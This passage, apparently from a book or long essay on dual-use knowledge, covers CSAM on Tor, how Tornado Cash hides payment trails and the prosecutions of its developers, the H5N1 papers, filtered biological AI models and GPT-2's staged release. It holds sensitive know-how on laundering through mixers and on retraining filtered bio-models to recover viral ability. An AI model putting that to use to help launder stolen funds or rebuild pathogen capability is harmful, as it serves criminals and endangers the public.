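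In August 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, asked the Tor Project to do more itself about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The charity's scanning software had found abuse images or videos on 44,336 onion services since 2017, according to its report *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable* (2025). That total covers eight years, so it can't meaningfully be expressed as a share of the 800,000 services estimated for 2025. The charity's counts for 2024 ranged from 5,240 to 30,536 services in periods of one to seven weeks, which gives some idea of how unstable such sites are. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation identified only 705 dark web addresses with such material in 2025, according to its *Commercial Dark Web URL Analysis*, but it gives priority to the open web.

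The Canadian figures also show that the forums mostly link to files stored elsewhere. The scanning found 2.9 million images and videos on the onion services themselves, and 29.9 million known or suspected ones that people on onion sites had linked to on ordinary file-hosting services. The companies that host those files can delete them when someone reports them. Police and charities cannot find a host to contact for the onion services, so the Canadian Centre sent its notices to the Tor Project. It had sent more than 19,000 by August 2025, and it told The Guardian that the Tor Project had taken no action.

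The Tor Project had earlier refused to block onion services because it feared that requests to block other kinds of material would follow. Owen and Savage called the refusal unfortunate, given the harm to children. As with Freenet, the practical worry is that if the Tor Project built a way to remove abuse sites, a court could order it to remove whistleblowing sites too, some of which are illegal where their readers live.

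Tor is more open to such pressure than Freenet. The Canadian Centre says that a few known people run the directory authorities, the servers that decide which relays belong to the network. These people have used this power against relays that threatened Tor's users, so in the charity's view, the obstacle to blocking sites is their values, not the technology. The charity is partly right, but removing a hostile relay does not require judging what people publish. Relays also can no longer see the addresses of the sites they list, so blocking sites inside the network would probably mean redesigning part of it. Anyone could also copy the code and run a network without the block, although it would start with very few users and so offer little anonymity.

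Muffett dismissed the coverage as an "extended propaganda rant" and pointed out that *The Guardian* has its own onion site. That doesn't answer the charity, which had asked the Tor Project to reduce the abuse and had not asked newspapers to leave Tor.

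## Tornado Cash and the liability of developers

Tor's critics asked its developers to change their software, but two governments prosecuted the developers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where a cryptocurrency payment came from. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov released the program in 2019. A year later they gave up the power to change its main parts, and much of the litigation depends on that decision.

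### What a blockchain reveals

Banks keep their customers' payments private, but a blockchain is a public ledger, kept by many independent computers, that permanently shows the sender's address, the recipient's address and the amount of every payment. An address is a string of characters rather than a name, but anyone who connects one to a person can then see that person's other transactions, as Judge Don Willett explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of Alice, whose friends repay her for dinner in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Because they know her address, they can look up everything else she has received or spent there.

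Tornado Cash breaks this trail with smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. The contracts hold pools of money, and each pool accepts deposits of only one size. On Ethereum the sizes are 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether. If people could choose their own amounts, an observer who saw 3.7 ether go in and 3.7 come out would easily connect the two.

Suppose Alice and four strangers each deposit 1 ether in the same pool. Alice's software picks a secret number and sends its hash along with her deposit, and the contract adds the hash to a public list. When she wants her money at a new address, her software produces a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind one of the hashes on the list, and that nobody has already withdrawn that deposit. The proof doesn't show which hash it is. If she revealed the secret itself, anyone could hash it and find her deposit. The contract checks the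 proof and pays 1 ether to the new address. As with Tor, users are harder to identify when there are more of them. An observer has a one in five chance of guessing whose deposit it was, or one in a thousand if 1,000 people have paid in.

Alice's new address is empty, so it can't pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and funding it from her old address would link the two. A third party called a relayer can instead submit the withdrawal, pay the fee and keep, say, 0.02 ether, so that Alice receives 0.98.

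Careless users still reveal links between their deposits and withdrawals, for example by withdrawing to an address they have used before. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) used such clues to link up to 34.7% of transactions on three blockchains. However, one of its three rules matches deposits to withdrawals by their order in time, which must sometimes produce false matches.

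### Giving up control in 2020

At first the developers could rewrite the pools' code, so depositors had to trust them not to freeze or take the money. A court or a kidnapper could also have forced them to do either. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up this power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable, meaning nobody can alter or delete them.

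An attack in May 2023 showed the benefit of making the pools immutable. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on new projects and optional features, and an attacker gained full control of these votes. The attacker took some tokens but could not use the votes to change the pools.

Although the pools had no operator, the developers had not given up everything. The project still had a website that let people use the pools without special skills, a form of governance, and a registry of relayers run by a contract that could be changed. For most withdrawals through a relayer, the registry collected a fee and paid it to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens.

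### Who used it

Tyler Almeida used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation and target him. Kevin Vitale started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his physical address. Both later joined a lawsuit against the sanctions. Their reasons are good, but two cases don't show how common such users were.

Misuse is easier to measure here than on Freenet or Tor, because both thefts and the deposits that follow them appear on the blockchain. The best-known figure is nonetheless unreliable. In *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the U.S. Department of the Treasury said that more than $7 billion had been laundered since 2019, but gave no method. Deposit counts in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) imply that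 the Ethereum pools had taken in about 4.7 million ether by June 2025, or $9.4 billion at an assumed average price of $2,000. Treasury's figure would be three quarters of this total, even though the total includes almost three years of later deposits. The $7 billion was therefore probably close to the value of all deposits made by 2022, lawful or not.

A Dutch court's figures are better. The judiciary's own summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024), gives $1.2 billion from 36 thefts that met certain selection criteria, and $2.2 billion without them. The larger sum is just under a quarter of the same rough total, and would be a larger share of the deposits made by 2022. *zkMixer* (2025), citing the analysis company Chainalysis, reports that more than 25% of deposits had links to illicit activity. The true share could be higher,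 because this kind of tracing finds stolen coins much more easily than it finds, for example, untaxed income.

None of these figures is a share of users. The 100-ether pool received a fifth of the deposits on Ethereum but 86% of the ether, so one gang laundering a very large theft can deposit more ether than thousands of people with small sums.

In the largest known case, the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea, stole $625 million from the online game Axie Infinity in 2022. The Dutch court found that almost $450 million of this went into Tornado Cash, while Treasury put the figure at $455 million. Treasury also traced $96 million from a theft that June to Tornado Cash. In his opinion, Willett cites an estimate that North Korea put more than 65% of its stolen cryptocurrency through Tornado Cash and similar services, known as mixers, in 2021, up from 21% in 2019. He also notes that the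 money pays for weapons of mass destruction and missiles.

### The sanctions of 2022

On 8 August 2022 Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. It listed the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts. Treasury complained that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls against money laundering, but by then nobody could have added controls to the pools.

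The contracts kept running, but the main websites went down and some exchanges blocked payments linked to the pools. Using data through the end of 2023, Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly Tornado Cash transactions on Ethereum were 72% lower after the announcement. Cristodaro and colleagues report a fall of more than 90% within a month on each of the three blockchains they studied.

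The two studies differ on how much money was left in the pools, which matters because that money provides cover for later withdrawals. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025. That fits better with the New York study, which found that all but the largest pool held more after the sanctions than before.

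It is also unclear which users left. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited about $63 million in the first eight weeks after the sanctions, and that only 75 had deposited before. Existing users can create new addresses, so this doesn't prove that new people had arrived. But someone like Almeida had good reason to obey the sanctions, while the Lazarus Group had less reason to because it was already under sanctions. As Willett noted, the listing did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

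### Contracts that nobody owns

Almeida, Vitale and four other users sued Treasury. The district court ruled against them, including on a free-speech claim that they did not pursue further. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favor, basing its decision on the word "property". The sanctions law lets the President block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own. Nobody can own the immutable pools, because nobody can change them, remove them or keep anyone else out.

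Treasury argued that the pools were at least contracts or services, which its regulations count as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and these programs have no second party to agree to anything. The district court had compared them to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Willett considered the pools a tool that someone might use to provide a service, not a service themselves, because a service requires human effort.

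Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Issues Rare Finding* (2024) points out that the ruling binds only the Fifth Circuit and protects only immutable contracts. Willett conceded that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law has real disadvantages, but left it to Congress to fix them. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) adds that the authorities can still pursue people for what they did with a technology that cannot itself be sanctioned.

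The US Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, but Cristodaro and colleagues found no recovery in its use by June. Storm and Pertsev were still facing criminal cases, which probably did not reassure users.

### The conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that he wanted to give people privacy, that users were responsible for how they used the tool, and that its design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse.

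The court treated the last point as part of the offence. It reasoned that concealing the origin of stolen coins is laundering, and that Tornado Cash did this exactly as its makers had designed it to. In its view, if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built that in. He took part in chat groups that discussed thefts and the stolen coins going into the pools, so he knew about the abuse, and he kept improving the software. When victims and investigators contacted him, he told them that he could do nothing. This was true of the pools, but only because of what he and his partners had done in 2020.

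This is consistent with the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which addressed whether the government could block a program, not whether its developers had committed a crime. Someone who releases something nobody can stop may still be responsible for releasing it, even if they have no control over it afterwards.

The judgment is less convincing when it says that Tornado Cash is not a legitimate tool, since by the court's own figures most of the money had no known criminal origin. A Dutch legal commentary, Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, criticizes the court for not properly explaining which of Pertsev's acts helped to launder which coins, or what he knew at the time of each act. General knowledge that thieves use a program is a low standard for liability, and the developers of PGP and Tor would meet it.

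According to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports the developers, Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 the appeal court had not set a hearing date, and a moderator at a conference panel hoped the hearing would be in 2027. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with code that nobody can change.

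### The trial of Roman Storm

American authorities arrested Storm in August 2023 on charges of conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions, and run an unlicensed money transmitting business, meaning one that moves money for other people. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors accused him of knowingly helping criminals conceal more than $1 billion. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

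The Justice Department then gave developers mixed signals. Matthew Galeotti, a senior official, said after the verdict that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that the department would approve no new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that only automates transactions between users. Yet prosecutors in New York asked to retry Storm in October 2026 on the two undecided charges. Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* noted that in the same week, Treasury told Congress that people can use mixers lawfully to protect their privacy. The department's policy gives developers limited reassurance, because it is not a law and a later administration can drop it.

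On 9 April 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard Storm's request to overturn his conviction. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, she asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked whether maintaining it was, he suggested that it could be, and she told him, "You were better off before you started talking." She did not rule that day.

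### Publishing code and running a service

Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog, is at one extreme. Customers sent their coins to his service, so he could have turned any of them away. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. A programmer who posts a mixer's code and never touches it again is at the other extreme. Prosecutors placed Storm near Sterlingov. They said he deployed, maintained and updated the software, and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. Even when they argued for holding the trial in New York, they made Tornado Cash look like a business by pointing to investors there and payments for a cloud service.

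Storm's lawyers replied that the business was legal and that ordinary people used it. They cited a recent Supreme Court ruling, *Cox v. Sony*, to argue that knowing about misuse does not prove an intent to help it. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor caused a stir in court by implying that people whose money had mixed with criminals' money might be liable too. That would put every honest depositor under suspicion, since each deposit makes stolen money harder to trace.

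The prosecutors' case is strongest where it relies on the fees and on features the developers added after they knew of the thefts. It is weaker where it relies on maintenance itself, because repairing a flaw also protects honest users, and a rule against maintenance would encourage developers to abandon their software as soon as they publish it.

It is harder to say whether the developers could have done anything useful with the parts they still controlled. Pertsev's defence, as quoted in Honolulu Bit Devs' *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Sentenced to 64 Months in Prison*, compared checks on the surrounding infrastructure to "adding extra locks to a door that lacks surrounding walls". The comparison is right for the Lazarus Group, whose programmers could send instructions straight to the contracts. It is less persuasive for ordinary criminals. Use fell steeply after the websites disappeared,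 which suggests that many people depended on them, although fear of the sanctions must explain some of the fall.

Cristodaro and colleagues propose that future mixers reject addresses that analysis companies have linked to crime. Someone would have to decide which addresses to reject, the kind of role that Freenet's founders refused to give anyone.

Some safeguards, however, need nobody in charge after release. For example, the developers chose the deposit size for each pool. At about $3,000 an ether, roughly the price in the spring of 2022, the Lazarus Group's $450 million was 150,000 ether, or 1,500 deposits in the 100-ether pool. Without the two largest pools, the group would have needed at least 150,000 deposits of 1 ether, more than twice as many as that pool has ever received. A donor like Almeida would hardly have noticed that the larger pools were missing. Anyone could have copied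 the code and opened a larger pool, but it would have started with no other users' deposits to hide among.

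## The H5N1 bird flu papers and the decisions of journals

In 2011, two teams of virologists with papers on bird flu had less freedom to publish than the developers of Tornado Cash, who needed nobody's approval to release their software. The virologists wanted to publish in *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors could refuse, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for the work. For several months, editors, officials and scientific advisers looked for a way to publish the discovery without the instructions for repeating it.

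### What the two laboratories had found

H5N1 is a flu virus that has killed huge numbers of birds and occasionally infects people, probably through direct contact with birds. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) puts the death rate among the few people known to have caught it by then at over 50%. The true rate may have been lower, since doctors can easily miss mild cases. The virus did not spread from person to person, but health officials worried that it might change and start to.

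Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu spreads in people, although a result in ferrets doesn't prove that the virus would spread the same way in humans. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier as saying that, until a few years earlier, respected virologists had believed H5N1 could never become airborne between mammals. The two papers were strong evidence that those virologists were wrong and that nature might produce a pandemic strain, but they also described how to make one.

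Fouchier had made part of the work public before any journal published it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* dates the controversy to September 2011, when he presented the work at a conference in Malta.

### The advice to leave out the details

Editors of leading journals had agreed in 2003 that they might sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its possible harm outweighed its value. *Science* gave Fouchier's paper special review, and *Nature* did the same for Kawaoka's. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research others could misuse, then examined both papers, but it had no legal power to block publication of either one.

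*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously that neither journal should publish its paper in full. It wanted them to print the main conclusions without the information needed to replicate the experiments. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that only selected scientists would have received the rest.

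This plan for partial publication assumed that different readers needed different parts of the papers. A health minister deciding whether to stockpile vaccine needed to know only that H5N1 could become airborne in mammals. A laboratory testing samples from sick poultry needed to know which mutations were dangerous, and so did anyone who wanted to make the virus. Redacting the papers would therefore have preserved the warning but lost most of the benefit to surveillance, unless someone could get the details to those laboratories safely.

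The editors of *Science* said their decision would depend heavily on whether the US government produced a written plan for giving the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. The information would be hard to keep secure under such a plan, because the laboratories that most need it are spread across many countries. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200.

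In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They defended the research as safe and important, but wanted time to answer the public alarm. The pause eventually lasted a year. It covered new experiments and did not settle what to do with the two finished papers.

### The Geneva meeting and the second vote

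The World Health Organization (WHO) called a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), the participants agreed that H5N1 might still cause a pandemic and that research on it should continue. They also favoured extending the moratorium and publishing the papers in full after a delay. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that Paul Keim, who chaired the US NSABB, and Anthony Fauci of the US NIH did not support full publication.

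Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the meeting had concluded it was impractical to give the details only to approved people. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who wanted much stricter control of such research, saw little point in restricting the papers because many flu researchers had already read them. He thought laboratory safety was more urgent. Export law was probably another obstacle, because the American exemption for freely available information would not have covered details that the journals had withheld. Sending them to a laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt might therefore have required a licence.

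The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It considered revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB explained the reversal in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The board supported open publication unless misuse posed a direct and near-term danger, or a danger too great for any benefit to justify. The majority now thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not immediately help an attacker. But they said the board would have to reconsider if Fouchier added information that would allow someone to make a virus with both properties.

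The six dissenters read the same manuscript but thought Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain. They also thought the paper could help someone misuse the viruses in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his group had worked with less harmful strains. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the ferret experiments had shown, and more openness among virologists might have helped settle it.

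The majority also worried about how other countries would react if the United States appeared to hold back information useful to public health. Their reaction mattered because countries where H5N1 is common supply the samples that everyone else uses to track it. Indonesia had stopped sharing its samples in 2007 in a dispute over access to vaccines.

All 18 voting members agreed that there was a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Nobody had built one in the three months since the first vote. The board had meant to recommend partial publication, but without a way to share the rest, partial publication would have denied the details to honest laboratories too. The NSABB report doesn't include the number of votes this changed. Kawaoka credited the change to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health, according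 to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, as an export of sensitive technology. American officials, by contrast, had exempted printed encryption code from export controls in Phil Karn's case. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been entitled to require a licence, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the main question.

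### The dispute over risks and benefits

Fouchier's main argument for publishing was that it would help surveillance. He said that a country that found the dangerous mutations in viruses from local birds should act "very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks", with vaccines and antiviral drugs as a last resort. The NSABB majority added that the findings might help officials judge which strains were most dangerous, and therefore which to include in vaccine stockpiles.

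He also thought that terrorists had much easier and probably more effective methods. The argument is reasonable for a small group with little training, which could not have used the papers anyway. It is weaker for a state laboratory, and it doesn't address accidents. After publication, more laboratories could repeat the work, and the virus could escape from any of them. The board had raised this concern in December, though it put deliberate misuse first.

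Events in 2014 made accidents seem more likely. As Epstein describes, leading US government laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be inactivated, discovered forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved a virus altered to cause a pandemic, but they happened in laboratories that should have had the world's best safety procedures.

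A successful attack or an escape could have killed people in every country, and few defences would have been ready in time. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's method, this is a reason against publication. Health services could not respond as fast as developers can patch software. A new flu vaccine took about six months to produce, and in the 2009 pandemic most of the American supply arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

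The dissenters on the board also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might become transmissible through different genetic changes from those the laboratories had found, and officials who watched for the published changes might miss them. The dissenters' best argument was that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. A list of warning signs is useful only if someone tests the right animals, reads the results within days and has the authority to act, and many of the countries concerned lacked at least one of these.

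The argument for publishing also relied on the chance that nature would produce a similar virus. It resembles the argument from counterfactual possession, with evolution in place of an attacker. The first condition of a 2013 US framework for funding H5N1 experiments was that researchers could create a more transmissible strain only if it could also arise naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Research on a pathogen that would never have existed outside the laboratory protects people from a danger that only the research creates.

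### Whether the papers helped surveillance

No later assessment seems to have established how much the two papers helped. In 2014 a group of scientists called for researchers to stop creating viruses that might cause a pandemic until someone had compared the risks and benefits credibly and quantitatively. A rival group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such comparisons are hard to make accurately because research results are often unexpected. That October the government paused funding for some of these experiments and commissioned a risk-benefit analysis, which a contractor delivered in 2016.

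The rivals' reply is fair, but it applies equally to the promise of better surveillance. If officials had stopped an outbreak early because they recognised a change described in one of the papers, that would be a convincing success, but no such case is well known.

The spread of H5N1 through American dairy cattle offers some indirect evidence for both sides. Laboratories now routinely check virus samples for changes associated with spread in mammals, as Fouchier had hoped. But scientists knew of some of these changes before 2011, so it is hard to say how much the two papers added. Officials confirmed the outbreak in March 2024, and later genetic studies suggested that the virus had already been in cattle for months, the kind of delay the dissenters had warned about.

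There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to make a weapon. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that publication was wise, because even opponents of publication did not think an attack was likely in any given year. They thought the benefits were too minor to justify a small chance of a pandemic.

### Control moves from journals to funders

In March 2012 the NSABB wrote that officials should identify dangerous research early, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. By then, the virus is in a freezer, several people know how to make it, and the researchers expect credit for the work. A funder can reject a project before it produces anything that could leak, and American policy has since concentrated on funding.

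The first such policy, also from March 2012, required extra review of federally funded work that combined any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment. It would have covered both H5N1 projects from the start. Stricter rules followed in 2013, 2017 and 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a tougher policy and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work in the meantime.

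The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work that could seriously harm society and is intended or substantially likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If a project might fall under the ban, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

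Journals still make the final decision on publication. The policy says only that editors "could consider" stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. It also does not ban privately funded experiments. A ban would require a new law, but institutions that take federal money must report these experiments.

Even supporters of tighter control dislike the policy's vague wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for stricter rules, said that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Other specialists told Infection Control Today, in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The wording is deliberately vague because researchers could avoid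 the old list of 15 agents by working on one that wasn't listed. But scientists now have to guess what a reviewer will consider serious harm to society, and they could lose their careers if they guess wrong.

The policy applies once a laboratory plans to make a biological agent designed with software. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Developers of biological AI models have therefore had to decide for themselves what to release.

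### AI models trained without human viruses

Biologists write DNA and proteins as strings of letters. An AI model trained on millions of these strings learns to predict missing letters, and researchers can use its predictions to estimate what a change in a gene will do. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model they trained on DNA from more than 100,000 species. In tests on a gene linked to breast cancer, it predicted which mutations were harmless with over 90% accuracy.

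Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced that anyone could have Evo 2's weights, code and training data. However, the developers had left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and they said Evo 2 would not give productive answers about them. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also left out many viral proteins. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing their weights.

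Leaving virus sequences out of Evo 2's training data is another form of partial publication. In early 2012 only a limited number of people had the details missing from the H5N1 papers, but most of the sequences left out of Evo 2 are in public databases, so a user with the weights can train the model on them. The exclusion can work only if that training is difficult or expensive.

Leaving out the sequences seemed to work well at first. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that it made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) then tested what happened when users trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had omitted, and in some cases the model quickly recovered the missing knowledge. The test could not show how much ability the exclusion had removed, because there was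 no version of Evo 2 trained on all the data to compare it with.

For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins. The models trained without them did worse on tasks involving viruses and about as well on everything else, and the gap on viral tasks was wider for larger models. Further training on the missing proteins closed the gap at every size. This took more compute for larger models, but only a modest amount even for the largest. The tasks measure how well a model predicts the properties of proteins, which is far from making a virus, so the study does not show how much danger excluding viral proteins prevents or how much returns when someone reverses the exclusion.

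Leaving out the data is still worth something. It stops people who would use the model as they found it, and it costs researchers on other subjects almost nothing. A vaccine laboratory can restore the missing ability as cheaply as an attacker can. But it is weak support for an irreversible release, because the attackers who matter most in biology are those with some technical skill, and they are the ones most able to undo it. (Developers of general language models filter their training data too, with results discussed under gpt-oss.)

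Some developers have kept human viruses in their training data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* included them because its models summarise sequences for analysis and do not generate new ones. *Protein Set Transformer* describes another virus model whose developers judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Both arguments are about what a particular model can do, which is a better basis for a decision than whether a virus is in the data, but both are also developers' assessments of their own models.

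Hosting a model offers more control. The public server for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, blocks certain viral proteins. In May 2026 OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would give more vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. This comes close to the controlled access that the NSABB wanted in 2012, since approved users can get answers without receiving anything they could copy and retrain. But Fouchier's details would have been most useful to laboratories in countries where H5N1 was common, and it is not clear that partnerships with the US government reach them.

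Withholding could still work for data that nobody has published yet. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels of control, depending on how much each type of pathogen data would add to a model's dangerous abilities, and separate rules for newly created data. A laboratory that measured which changes make a virus spread could then share the results with approved researchers without putting them in a public database. But someone would have to decide which researchers in which countries to approve, and the participants in Geneva had found no practical way to do that for two papers.

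## GPT-2 and staged release

In 2019 OpenAI tried partial publication, which the US biosecurity board had initially recommended for the bird flu papers. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs of English. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version until November. This method, called staged release, was new to most AI researchers. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and anyone can now train an equivalent model for less than a hundred dollars.

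### What GPT-2 did and what OpenAI feared

GPT-2 continues a text that a user has started by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. If the opening is in the style of a news report, the continuation is too. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model learned this from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

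GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. The failures would not have troubled a propagandist much, because another attempt cost almost nothing.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. People already did all of this by hand, so the danger was that GPT-2 would make it less work. In a made-up example, a person who takes 20 minutes to write a fake product review would need 333 hours to write a thousand. If GPT-2 wrote the drafts, and the person spent 30 seconds reading each one and kept half, a thousand reviews would take about 17 hours. OpenAI had already trained a version of GPT-2 on Amazon reviews that could write a review to match a chosen star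 rating.

OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although newspapers and critics often said that OpenAI had described GPT-2 that way. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss what to publish.

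### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for running the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

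(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those figures.)

Each release served as a test for the next. If spammers had started using the 355-million-parameter model, OpenAI could not have recalled it, but could still have withheld the two larger ones. AT&T's trial of Publius did not allow this, because the researchers gave away the complete program at the start.

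Between releases, OpenAI gave four universities access to the larger models. Cornell studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias and the University of Texas worked on detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the template agreement, whose terms were demanding for a university that wanted to find fault with a model. A partner had to report every four weeks, submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and get OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

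OpenAI also watched public forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning, but no sign that anyone had written code to do so. The talk had faded by mid-May. OpenAI thought the press coverage had prompted it, so the public warning had drawn the attention of some people interested in misusing the model. The report concedes that forums could reveal little about state agencies or skilled criminals, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

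Useful applications appeared quickly. People built a tool that completed lines of code, writing aids, and a text adventure game, and Grammarly published a paper on using the model to correct grammar.

### How credible readers found the text

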